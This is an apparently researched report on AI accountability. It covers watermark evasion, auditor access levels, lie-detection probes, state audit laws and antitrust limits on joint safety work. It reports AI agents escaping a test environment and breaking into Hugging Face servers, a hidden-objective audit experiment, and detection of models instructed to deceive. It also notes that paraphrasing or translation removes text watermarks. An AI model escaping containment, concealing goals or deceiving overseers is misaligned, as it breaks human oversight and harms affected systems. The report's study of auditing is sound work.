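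A stronger objection is that watermarks can be removed. Paraphrasing by another model greatly weakens a text watermark, and translation destroys it. Light editing usually leaves enough of a long passage intact for the watermark to be detected. A watermark can therefore catch careless users, such as a student who pastes in AI text or a site that publishes thousands of unedited articles, but a determined fraudster will get past it. This is a reason never to assume that a human wrote an unmarked text, but the watermark still has some value.

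Forgery could do more damage, because a forger could make an honest person's writing look machine-made. When the European Commission (2026) assessed methods for marking text, its criteria included how hard a mark is to learn and forge. An attacker who can query a detector freely has a better chance of learning the pattern, which is a reason to restrict access to it. Cryptographers have also designed marks that anyone can check with a public key, but that key can't be used to forge them.

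False accusations are the most serious problem for writers. Developers often advertise an error rate of 1%, but for many watermarks that is an average over all the secret keys a company might have drawn. A company draws one key and keeps using it. Dao and colleagues give an example in which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average is 1%, but a company with one of the bad keys would wrongly flag 10% of human writing until it changed keys.

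The researchers then measured actual error rates for 1,000 keys per method. With their own reconstruction of textGrain, up to 4.5% of the keys flagged more than 1.5% of unmarked text. The SynthID detector did far worse on text unlike the unmarked sample used to set its threshold. When the researchers set the threshold using ordinary web pages, the detector wrongly flagged more than a third of unmarked Python code with an average key. They suspect that Google uses this detector but could not confirm it.

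A much stricter detection threshold is an easy fix for part of this problem. If a university checked 10,000 honest essays at a 1% error rate, it would accuse about 100 innocent students. Dao and colleagues propose a threshold at which the average key would flag one unmarked text in 40,000. At that threshold, their version of textGrain still caught 99.9% of marked 1,000-token passages, though shorter passages became harder to detect. This fix doesn't work for the SynthID detector, because its error rate depends on how closely new texts resemble the sample.

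Changing the detector's threshold does not help a student who wrote an essay and then asked Claude to polish it. The mark would correctly show that Claude was involved, and a teacher might wrongly conclude that Claude was the author. This supports OpenAI's concern about non-native speakers. Schools can reduce the harm by treating a detected mark as a reason to talk to the student and never as proof of cheating. The student also needs a way to contest the result, which is difficult when the company that made the watermark also sets the threshold and decides who may use the detector.

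The privacy objection depends on how a company assigns its keys. Anthropic says that its watermark carries nothing that could identify a user. The SynthID-Text method, as published, doesn't carry identifying information either, but a company that secretly gave each customer a different key could trace a text by seeing which key matched. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a company was doing this, and they have trouble establishing that a watermark is there at all. Desyatirikov ran a published test in ten configurations on a Claude model that Anthropic says is marked, and it never detected the mark. A redesigned test did find a suspicious pattern, but the model had refused so many of the requests that the result was inconclusive. Confirming Anthropic's claim would require an auditor with access to the company's systems.

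## Outside audits and access to the inside of models

An auditor would need to see a secret key to confirm that Claude's text carries a watermark. Judging whether a model is safe may require much more access, including to the numbers inside the model and the data it learned from. The leading AI companies now accept outside testing in principle, but they still disagree with auditors over how much outsiders may see and what they may publish. Much of the industry also opposes legally required audits.

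### Levels of access

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Researchers classify an auditor's access by how much of this process the auditor can see.

| Access | What the auditor sees | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the auditor's questions | Finding dangerous abilities and bad behavior by trying many questions |
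| Grey-box | Also some numbers behind each answer, such as the probability of each word | Seeing how close the model came to answering differently |
| White-box | Also the activations and the weights | Looking for signs of lying or hidden aims that the answers don't reveal |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, internal test results, company records and staff | Checking how the company built the model and whether it follows its own rules |

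The last kind can go with any of the others, since an auditor can interview staff without seeing a single weight.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models calls for "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that black-box access might be enough for a minor model update, while a much more capable release might need grey-box access.

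In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest the auditor could rule out any significant deception. They placed the best current practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. Several of the contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and would gain business if audits became routine, which makes their admission about the top two levels more believable.

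A recent investigation shows how limited outside access can be. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even black-box access to it.

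### What a look inside adds

In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues had teams search a model for a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data found it, while the team that could only query the model did not.

This result is good evidence for deeper access but weaker evidence for interpretability. The successful team had two things the other lacked, and one of them, the training data, can reveal an objective without any examination of activations. The teams were also playing a game in which there was something to find, and the auditor of a commercial model can't know that in advance.

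Goyal and colleagues ran tests that compared the kinds of access. In one, they trained small detectors to spot lies told by four freely downloadable language models, which had answered true-or-false questions after being told either to be truthful or to deceive. They varied what the detector could see and how many labeled replies it learned from. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

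The detectors averaged 0.90 when they learned from 3,000 replies without access to the models' layers. With access to one layer, they averaged 0.92 after learning from only 100 replies and 0.98 after learning from 3,000. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, though one of the four models was an exception.

The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On two models, they did no better than chance at detecting one new kind of lie, in which a model changes its answer under pressure. More data often made results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, as did more access for some kinds. The researchers suspect that the detectors had partly learned to recognize an instruction to lie. This is a serious weakness because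 developers won't have labeled examples of how a model deceives them.

Internal access mattered far less for a fairness audit, which compared a model's average predictions for two groups of people. An auditor can calculate those averages from the model's answers alone, so asking more questions helped more than seeing the layers. But seeing the layers was essential for catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. An auditor who saw only a yes-or-no answer did no better than chance, while one who saw every layer scored roughly 0.69 on average. Goyal and colleagues ran both tests on small models built for the purpose, so the exact figures may not carry over to a commercial chatbot.

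As of late 2026, examining a model's internals can help auditors catch a known kind of lie, but they can't use it to certify that the model is honest. These results cover only one family of methods, so better detectors may exist or may soon be built.

### Who resists what

There is no sign of an organized campaign against interpretability itself. AI companies produce much of the research, and Anthropic ran the hidden-objective experiment on its own initiative. A company that examines its own model can fix the faults it finds before anyone else knows about them. It risks lawsuits or lost customers only when an outsider examines the model and can tell the public. The disputes are therefore mostly about outsiders' access, their right to publish, and legal duties.

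In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions in response, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

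Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets. Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) recounts that both companies still wanted strict control on October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

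The companies' replies partly confirm the story. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. That right is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. OpenAI said that it doesn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes secret details and evaluators can say when the cuts were large.

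OpenAI's rule may not be a fair compromise, because secrets and dangers can be hard to tell apart. Another person who knew of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies call crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A reader who learns that OpenAI made large cuts can't tell whether it cut a training recipe or a warning. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator.

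### The OpenAI dismissals

In autumn 2026, OpenAI had a dispute over what staff may tell an evaluator. It fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

A week later, OpenAI publicly called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

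The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

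Both accounts could be partly true, since Korbak may have had a duty to talk to METR and still have told it something that OpenAI's policies forbade. OpenAI has not said what the three shared, so outsiders can't judge whether the policies protected real secrets or kept METR from learning about a risk. The messages and the written policies could largely settle that question. Whatever OpenAI's motive, other OpenAI employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator, an effect the researchers said they feared. An audit contract could reduce this effect by naming the staff who may speak freely and the subjects they may cover.

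### Audit duties in US law

Legislators in three states have tried to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, and the White House has obtained a voluntary promise.

| Measure | Audit clause | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (2024) | Annual independent audit | Governor vetoed the whole bill |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Third-party audits in earlier versions | Legislators removed it before passage |
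| New York, RAISE Act (2025) | Third-party audits in the bill as introduced | Absent from the final law |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | Annual independent audit | Became law, with audits from 2028 |
| White House accord (2026) | Companies hire outside auditors by December 31 | Six companies agreed, without penalties |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their use was, so the veto doesn't show that the audit clause was unacceptable. An expert group on AI policy in California later recommended third-party audits.

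Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, tried again with SB 53. San Francisco Public Press reports that he softened the bill after technology lobbyists complained that it imposed too many constraints. Late amendments cut the fines, relaxed the reporting rules and eliminated the audits. Goyal and colleagues point out that the remaining requirements were so narrow that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger a mandatory report.

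New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit clause (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss to months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill (Transformer, *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*). In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with language almost identical to SB 53 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). Legislative leaders won back some provisions, but not the audits (City & State, 2025). The signed law requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*).

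Once two large states had nearly the same law, opponents of audits in Illinois had a new argument. Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of AI start-ups, complained that the audit clause broke the principle that all three states would follow one framework. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* also reports his warning that audits would be expensive for start-ups with few or no lawyers. The cost objection is weak because the audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though Kudon expects more companies to pass that threshold as the industry grows.

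OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the Illinois bill, and the trade associations lobbied against it. OpenAI said it wanted a national standard for the most capable models. Both companies already work with outside evaluators, so a legal duty to do so might cost them less than it would a rival that doesn't.

John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, made the strongest early criticism, saying he could see nothing in the bill to stop a next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor. Legislators then amended it at the request of Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that wants AI regulation. The changes specified who could be an auditor and what an audit should include, protected proprietary information, moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028, and made clear that the bill created no civil liability. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5.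 Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether a developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and complied with it. The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for this check, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and take no notes away. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state government also gets a redacted copy, so it can't easily check whether the redactions hide a danger.

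The act does not require an interpretability audit, since its audit clause never mentions model internals. If a developer's plan contains few commitments, an auditor will have little to check. NYU Stern quotes one plan in which the company says only that it "may also solicit external expert input". But the section that auditors check also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a company claimed that its model never deceives its developers, an auditor could reasonably ask for evidence, perhaps including white-box tests.

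The White House terms are looser. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on December 3 they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. The auditors will therefore start work before the standards are due. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

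The accord probably can't replace the Illinois audits. The state's act lets a developer follow federal rules instead of its own only if the federal rules require independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

### Weighing the companies' reasons

Companies are right to worry about the theft of model weights, because anyone who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. But an auditor can run tests on the company's computers without taking a copy, and the lie-detection results suggest that activations from one layer may provide most of the benefit of white-box access for that task. Those activations would be far less useful to a thief than the weights. However, a dishonest company could tamper with one layer's activations more easily than with those of all layers.

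Trade secrets are harder to protect because evaluators remember what they see. The companies and evaluators have discussed having company staff observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Observers would guard secrets, but employees might speak less freely in front of them. Limiting evaluators to one company at a time would slow leaks to rivals, but there are few experts, and each company would have fewer of them available.

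That shortage was the trade associations' main argument in Illinois. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*, Bos (2026) said on behalf of NetChoice that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" to apply standards that nobody had written. Supporters of audits agree that auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues want their number to grow quickly and propose an accreditation program.

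But "non-existent" is an overstatement. METR had investigated OpenAI by late August, and in September Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first evaluator to work inside the company. Six companies have since agreed to hire auditors within four weeks. Choosing auditors on their own terms is easier than meeting a legal standard, but the agreement shows that the companies expect to find some. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some established evaluators also face attacks over their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that supports much AI safety work. These attacks could make it harder to agree on which evaluators are acceptable.

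After amendments gave companies an extra year and set qualifications for auditors, NetChoice's Bos still asked legislators to remove the audit provisions entirely. Bos suggested instead an independent study of whether enough auditors and standards exist, with audits to begin only once they do. The question is clear, but the proposal sets no deadline and no number of auditors that would be enough. It also leaves out the effect of demand, since few people will train for a job that no client has to pay for. The 2028 start date deals with the shortage better.

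Nobody can certify from a model's activations that it doesn't deceive, so the immaturity of the methods is a sound objection to a law that would require auditors to do this. It is a poor objection to the Illinois act, under which auditors mostly check whether a company did what it said it would do. Bos also objected to vague terms, including "unreasonable" risk and "severe emotional distress" to children, but neither phrase appears in the enacted section that auditors check.

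Companies also have reason to fear that audit findings will be used in court, because an audit that identifies a danger creates a record that the company knew of it. The Illinois amendments rule out new civil liability, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines are small, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. A private plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case might still quote a published report. From the public's point of view, this legal exposure is partly the purpose of an audit. The larger risk to the public is that companies will commission narrow audits and write less down. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided it leaves no gap in liability for harm.

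### Safety work as an argument against rules

Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can also use safety techniques to fend off regulation. A company that pays for evaluations can tell lawmakers that it already has the problem under control, and steer them toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. On this view, a company's enthusiasm for interpretability research may be part of its resistance to outside rules.

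The White House accord fits that argument fairly well, because the companies made an unenforceable promise while their trade associations fought a duty that a state could enforce. The Illinois record fits it less well. OpenAI and Anthropic supported a binding audit law, and its opponents told legislators that the methods and the auditors weren't ready, not that existing safety work made the law unnecessary. Motives are hard to prove either way, but how a company responds when lawmakers try to make its voluntary practice a legal duty is better evidence than the practice alone.

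*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could train auditors and write the standards that NetChoice said were missing. It would also give the largest developers a shared say in how demanding those standards are, and a reason to tell lawmakers that nothing more is needed.

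## When rivals agree to hold a safety technology back

An industry body that tests AI models would bring rival developers together to decide what counts as safe. The developers could also agree there that none of them will introduce a safety feature before the others. No public evidence shows that AI developers have made such an agreement, but carmakers, cigarette makers and banks have all been accused of similar ones.

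### When a firm would break ranks

If one firm sells a safer product, its rivals' products look dangerous by comparison. Regulators learn what is possible and may demand it from everyone. People injured by the older products can point to the new one in court as proof that a safer design existed. US evidence law gives a firm some protection when it made the improvement itself, but most courts don't extend that protection to a rival's improvement.

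Suppose a firm expects to sell its product for *N* more years. If it breaks ranks, it earns an extra *g* a year for the *y* years before its rivals catch up. After that, every firm bears the cost of the safer design, and the firm earns *l* less a year than if they had all held back. It may also face a one-time cost *K*, from lawsuits over its old product or retaliation by rivals. It does better to break ranks if

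*g* × *y* > *l* × (*N* − *y*) + *K*.

The table uses invented values of $30 million for *g*, $15 million for *l* and ten years for *N*.

| Years before rivals catch up | Gain during the lead | Loss afterwards | Net result if *K* is zero | Net result if *K* is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $150 million | −$150 million | −$250 million |
| 2 | $60 million | $120 million | −$60 million | −$160 million |
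| 4 | $120 million | $90 million | +$30 million | −$70 million |
| 6 | $180 million | $60 million | +$120 million | +$20 million |

Firms that want to hold one another to the agreement can therefore shorten the lead, for example by sharing patents, or raise *K* with threats. They also have to deal with outsiders. A newcomer has no old product that could lose sales or draw lawsuits, so it will sell the safer one as soon as that is profitable, unless the established firms control something it needs.

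Firms may also hold back without any agreement, because each works out separately that its lead would be too short.

### The carmakers' patent agreement

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring to end competition in developing and installing pollution-control equipment, and in buying outsiders' patents on that equipment, according to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*.

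According to The Pop History Dig, a popular history site, the carmakers had agreed in 1953 to research pollution jointly. In 1955 they added a cross-licensing agreement, which let each firm use the others' patents. A carmaker that invented a better device would then have had almost no lead over the others, so it would have had little reason to pay for the research. But cross-licensing can also spread a good device through an industry without patent fights, and the carmakers defended their arrangement as cooperation.

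The government also said the carmakers used the agreement to limit what they would pay outside companies for patents. Time's *Autos* noted that W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry had developed exhaust controls, which the carmakers rejected in favor of two systems of their own. According to the suit, the carmakers finally installed controls only because outsiders had developed similar devices.

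These claims never went to trial. In October 1969, the court entered a consent decree, a negotiated settlement that a judge turns into a binding order. The carmakers admitted no wrongdoing but had to end their joint efforts. The decree barred them from sharing confidential emissions technology and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

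Twenty-two states, localities and individuals then sued over the alleged 16-year conspiracy. A federal appeals court dismissed the suits in 1976 (Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976)). The plaintiffs had conceded by 1973 that they weren't trying to prove any specific delay (opinion in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*), so the litigation never established how much sooner cars would have become cleaner without the agreement.

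The agreement may not have made much difference. Few pollution controls reached new cars between 1953 and 1969, as one would expect under either a conspiracy or ordinary competition. The systems cost buyers up to $50 each, and nearly all the benefit of one car's cleaner exhaust goes to other people. In the formula, *g* would have been close to zero, and each carmaker might have held back on its own.

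### Liggett's XA cigarette

Researchers announced in 1953 that tar from cigarette smoke caused tumors on the backs of mice. Liggett, one of the smaller American cigarette makers, secretly repeated the experiment, got the same result, and began looking for an additive that would reduce the harm. It spent more than $15 million and tested over 200 substances, according to a newspaper report in Media Awareness Project's *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette*. The most promising additive combined the metal palladium with a magnesium compound. Tar from the treated tobacco caused fewer tumors in mice, and Liggett called the new cigarette XA.

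James Mold, a former assistant research director at Liggett, testified in a smoker's wrongful-death case that the company dropped XA in about 1979 for fear of lawsuits (*James D. Mold* on SourceWatch, a watchdog group's wiki). Liggett might have seemed likely to sell XA even if its rivals held back, because it had a patent on XA and a small market share. But selling a safer cigarette would have looked like an admission that other cigarettes were unsafe. One executive wrote that any domestic activity would "increase risk of cancer litigation on existing products", according to SourceWatch.

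Liggett also required a lawyer at every XA meeting and had its law department collect all notes, so that it could call them privileged and refuse to produce them in court (Media Awareness Project's *Did Tobacco Firms Squelch 'Safe' Cigarette?*).

The evidence that a rival also threatened Liggett is less clear. In a lawsuit filed in 1999, the US government said that Brown & Williamson had threatened Liggett's "very existence" if it sold XA. The government said the company had also threatened to exclude Liggett from the industry's trade association and joint legal defense (SourceWatch's *Project XA*). These claims come from findings the government asked the court to make, so they are one side's account. SourceWatch's other page on XA describes an apparent threat from Philip Morris instead. Both firms may have made threats, or one account may be mistaken.

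If there was no threat, Liggett probably broke no competition law, since a company may decide by itself not to sell a product.

It is also uncertain whether XA would have saved lives. The cigarette industry had long made the self-serving but partly sound argument that tests on mouse skin had no relevance to human lungs. Painting tar on skin doesn't imitate years of inhaling smoke, and the test could not measure XA's effect on heart disease. Some smokers who would otherwise have quit might have switched to XA, believing it was safe. Only long studies of people who smoked XA could have settled the question, and Liggett never put it on sale.

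### Banks, exchanges and credit default swaps

A credit default swap works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. Banks traded these contracts privately and earned the spread, the difference between the prices at which they bought and sold. Moving the trade to an exchange threatened that income because everyone would see the prices. It would also make trading safer, since an exchange would usually put a clearing house between the two sides, so that if one trader collapsed, the other would still be paid.

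The exchanges needed two things they didn't own. One was the "Final Price", which comes from an auction held after a default and determines how much sellers of protection owe. If the auction values a defaulted bond at 30 cents on the dollar, someone who sold $10 million of protection pays $7 million. Mondaq's *EU competition investigation into credit default swaps* explains that ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, claimed to own this price. The other was the main indices of swap prices, which belonged to Markit, a financial data company.

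In July 2013 the European Commission charged ISDA, Markit and 13 investment banks with breaking competition law. It suspected the banks of working together to shut out Deutsche Börse in 2007 and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange in 2008. It also objected that ISDA and Markit had refused to license the price and the indices for exchange trading. The Commission wrote in its announcement, reposted by the business chamber EACCNY, that this might have blocked or delayed a safer and cheaper market.

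The European Commission dropped the case against all 13 banks in December 2015 for lack of evidence (Business Recorder). ISDA and Markit then promised to license the price and the indices on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and the Commission made those promises binding in July 2016. It never found that anyone had broken the law. AlixPartners economists working for Markit had argued that the Commission's theory didn't fit the way the market worked (AlixPartners, *IHS Markit*).

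In the United States, investors sued many of the same banks, along with ISDA and Markit, and the defendants settled for about $1.86 billion, a large sum given that European regulators could not find enough evidence against the banks. But US law triples the damages in such cases, so even defendants who expect to win may prefer to settle. For example, a 10% chance of losing $18.6 billion at trial is an expected loss of $1.86 billion, before legal fees.

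### What competition law can do

Competition law can break up an agreement to hold a technology back, and it can give outsiders access to an input they need, as the licensing promises did for exchanges. But it depends on proof that firms agreed, because separate decisions to hold back are generally legal. That proof is often in documents that lawyers have taken care to protect.

Such cases also come late. The carmakers' decree took effect 16 years after their first agreement, and the exchanges waited eight or nine years for the licensing promises. Stopping an agreement doesn't make anyone adopt the technology. After 1969 each carmaker was free to compete on clean exhaust, but only emission standards made them all do so.

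A ban can also stop useful cooperation. Chrysler warned in 1969 that the government's charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. The prediction was self-interested but reasonable, since engineers who can't share confidential results may repeat one another's failures. By 1981 the Justice Department was willing to let the decree lapse. A court blocked that because the department had not followed the required procedure, then approved a modified decree in 1982.

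### Joint safety commitments among AI developers

AI developers have good reasons to want some agreements with each other. For example, two firms that each fear losing users by watermarking first could agree to start on the same day. But because this would be an agreement between competitors about their products, their lawyers would have to check whether it was legal.

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to joint testing of models. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), by a legal researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that they might condemn a joint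 pause in development without hearing a justification.

| Way of arranging a pause | Felstead's view of the legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but one firm's failed test still limits another's output |
| The developers sign a formal agreement to pause | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output |

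Firm commitments, penalties for cheating, and other features that would make a pause work would also prove that the rivals had an agreement. A safety motive might not excuse it under antitrust law. When an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the defense.

Fear of the law can stop cooperation that is legal, though nobody can count the projects that companies never started because of it. Suppose a developer values a joint test at $5 million but sees a 1% chance that it will lead to a lawsuit costing $600 million. The expected cost is $6 million, so the developer declines, even though it would almost certainly win. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*,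 suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason, though protecting trade secrets would explain it equally well.

Official guidance would help, but in December 2024 the US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In early 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, with an April deadline (DLA Piper (2026)), and they were still working on the replacement in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026)).

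Companies already have some antitrust protection. A law on joint research requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. It excludes agreements to restrict output. Another law lets companies share information about cyber threats. Developers can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan before they start. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that such routes leave more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

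The issue reached court in September 2026. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for the leading developers to slow down together, and said the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly said they agreed the same day, according to the complaint described in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Altman later said OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption.

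Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies. They argue that an agreed slowdown would reduce the value of what they pay for, though they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and contains no internal documents. The complaint also doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

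Public support for slowing down is weak evidence of a binding agreement to do so. OpenAI has confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, but joint work on safety can be legal. The alleged agreement would also differ from the one the government accused the carmakers of making, because its stated purpose is to give safety work time to catch up. Even so, the suit gives every developer's lawyers a reason to be cautious.

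Officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration suspects the companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. But Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to protect legitimate joint work on security risks. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators tried to add a narrow exemption to that bill earlier in the year.

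Most of the competition-law experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance. One pointed to a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Guidance could distinguish agreements that set a minimum from those that set a maximum. If developers agree to run at least a certain test, each can still do more or introduce a better method. But agreeing that nobody will release a safety feature before the others removes the lead that makes such a feature worth developing. Minimums still need checking, because the largest firms could set one that smaller rivals can't afford. Publishing the terms and letting any developer join would make both abuses easier to spot.

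A pause sets a maximum by design, so this distinction doesn't protect companies that arrange one privately. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a set threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this solution the least likely in the near term.

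## Binding standards: airbags, exhaust controls and automatic braking

The 1969 smog suit left each carmaker free to compete on clean exhaust, but buyers had little reason to pay for it. A 1970 law set exhaust limits that every new car had to meet. This kind of rule, called a performance standard, sets the result a product must achieve and a test for it, but leaves the design to the maker. If no existing product can pass the test, the rule is called technology-forcing, because firms have to invent something to comply.

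The US government tried to impose two binding standards on the same carmakers at about the same time, one for exhaust and one for airbags. New cars had catalytic converters within five years of the exhaust law, but airbags did not become compulsory in every new car until 1998, 29 years after the first proposal.

### Airbags from the first proposal to the repeal

The first federal safety standards for cars required seat belts, but by 1970 only 25% to 30% of motorists wore them, according to Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. In 1969 the Transportation Department proposed requiring passive restraints, which protect occupants without any action on their part. Examples are airbags and automatic belts, which run from the door and close around the occupant. When a car hit a barrier at up to 30 mph, the injuries measured on a dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall had to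 stay within set limits.

In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, then a senior Ford executive, complained to President Nixon in the Oval Office. Iacocca, unaware that he was being taped, told Nixon that "safety has really killed all our business", according to Cook's *The case for (some) regulation, part 2*. That October NHTSA, the federal auto safety agency, approved a cheaper alternative to airbags for the next few years, an ignition interlock that kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up.

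The carmakers also sued. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the requirement for passive restraints but rejected the test dummy specification because it was too loose to ensure that different laboratories would get the same result. NHTSA had to write a better specification before it could enforce the rule.

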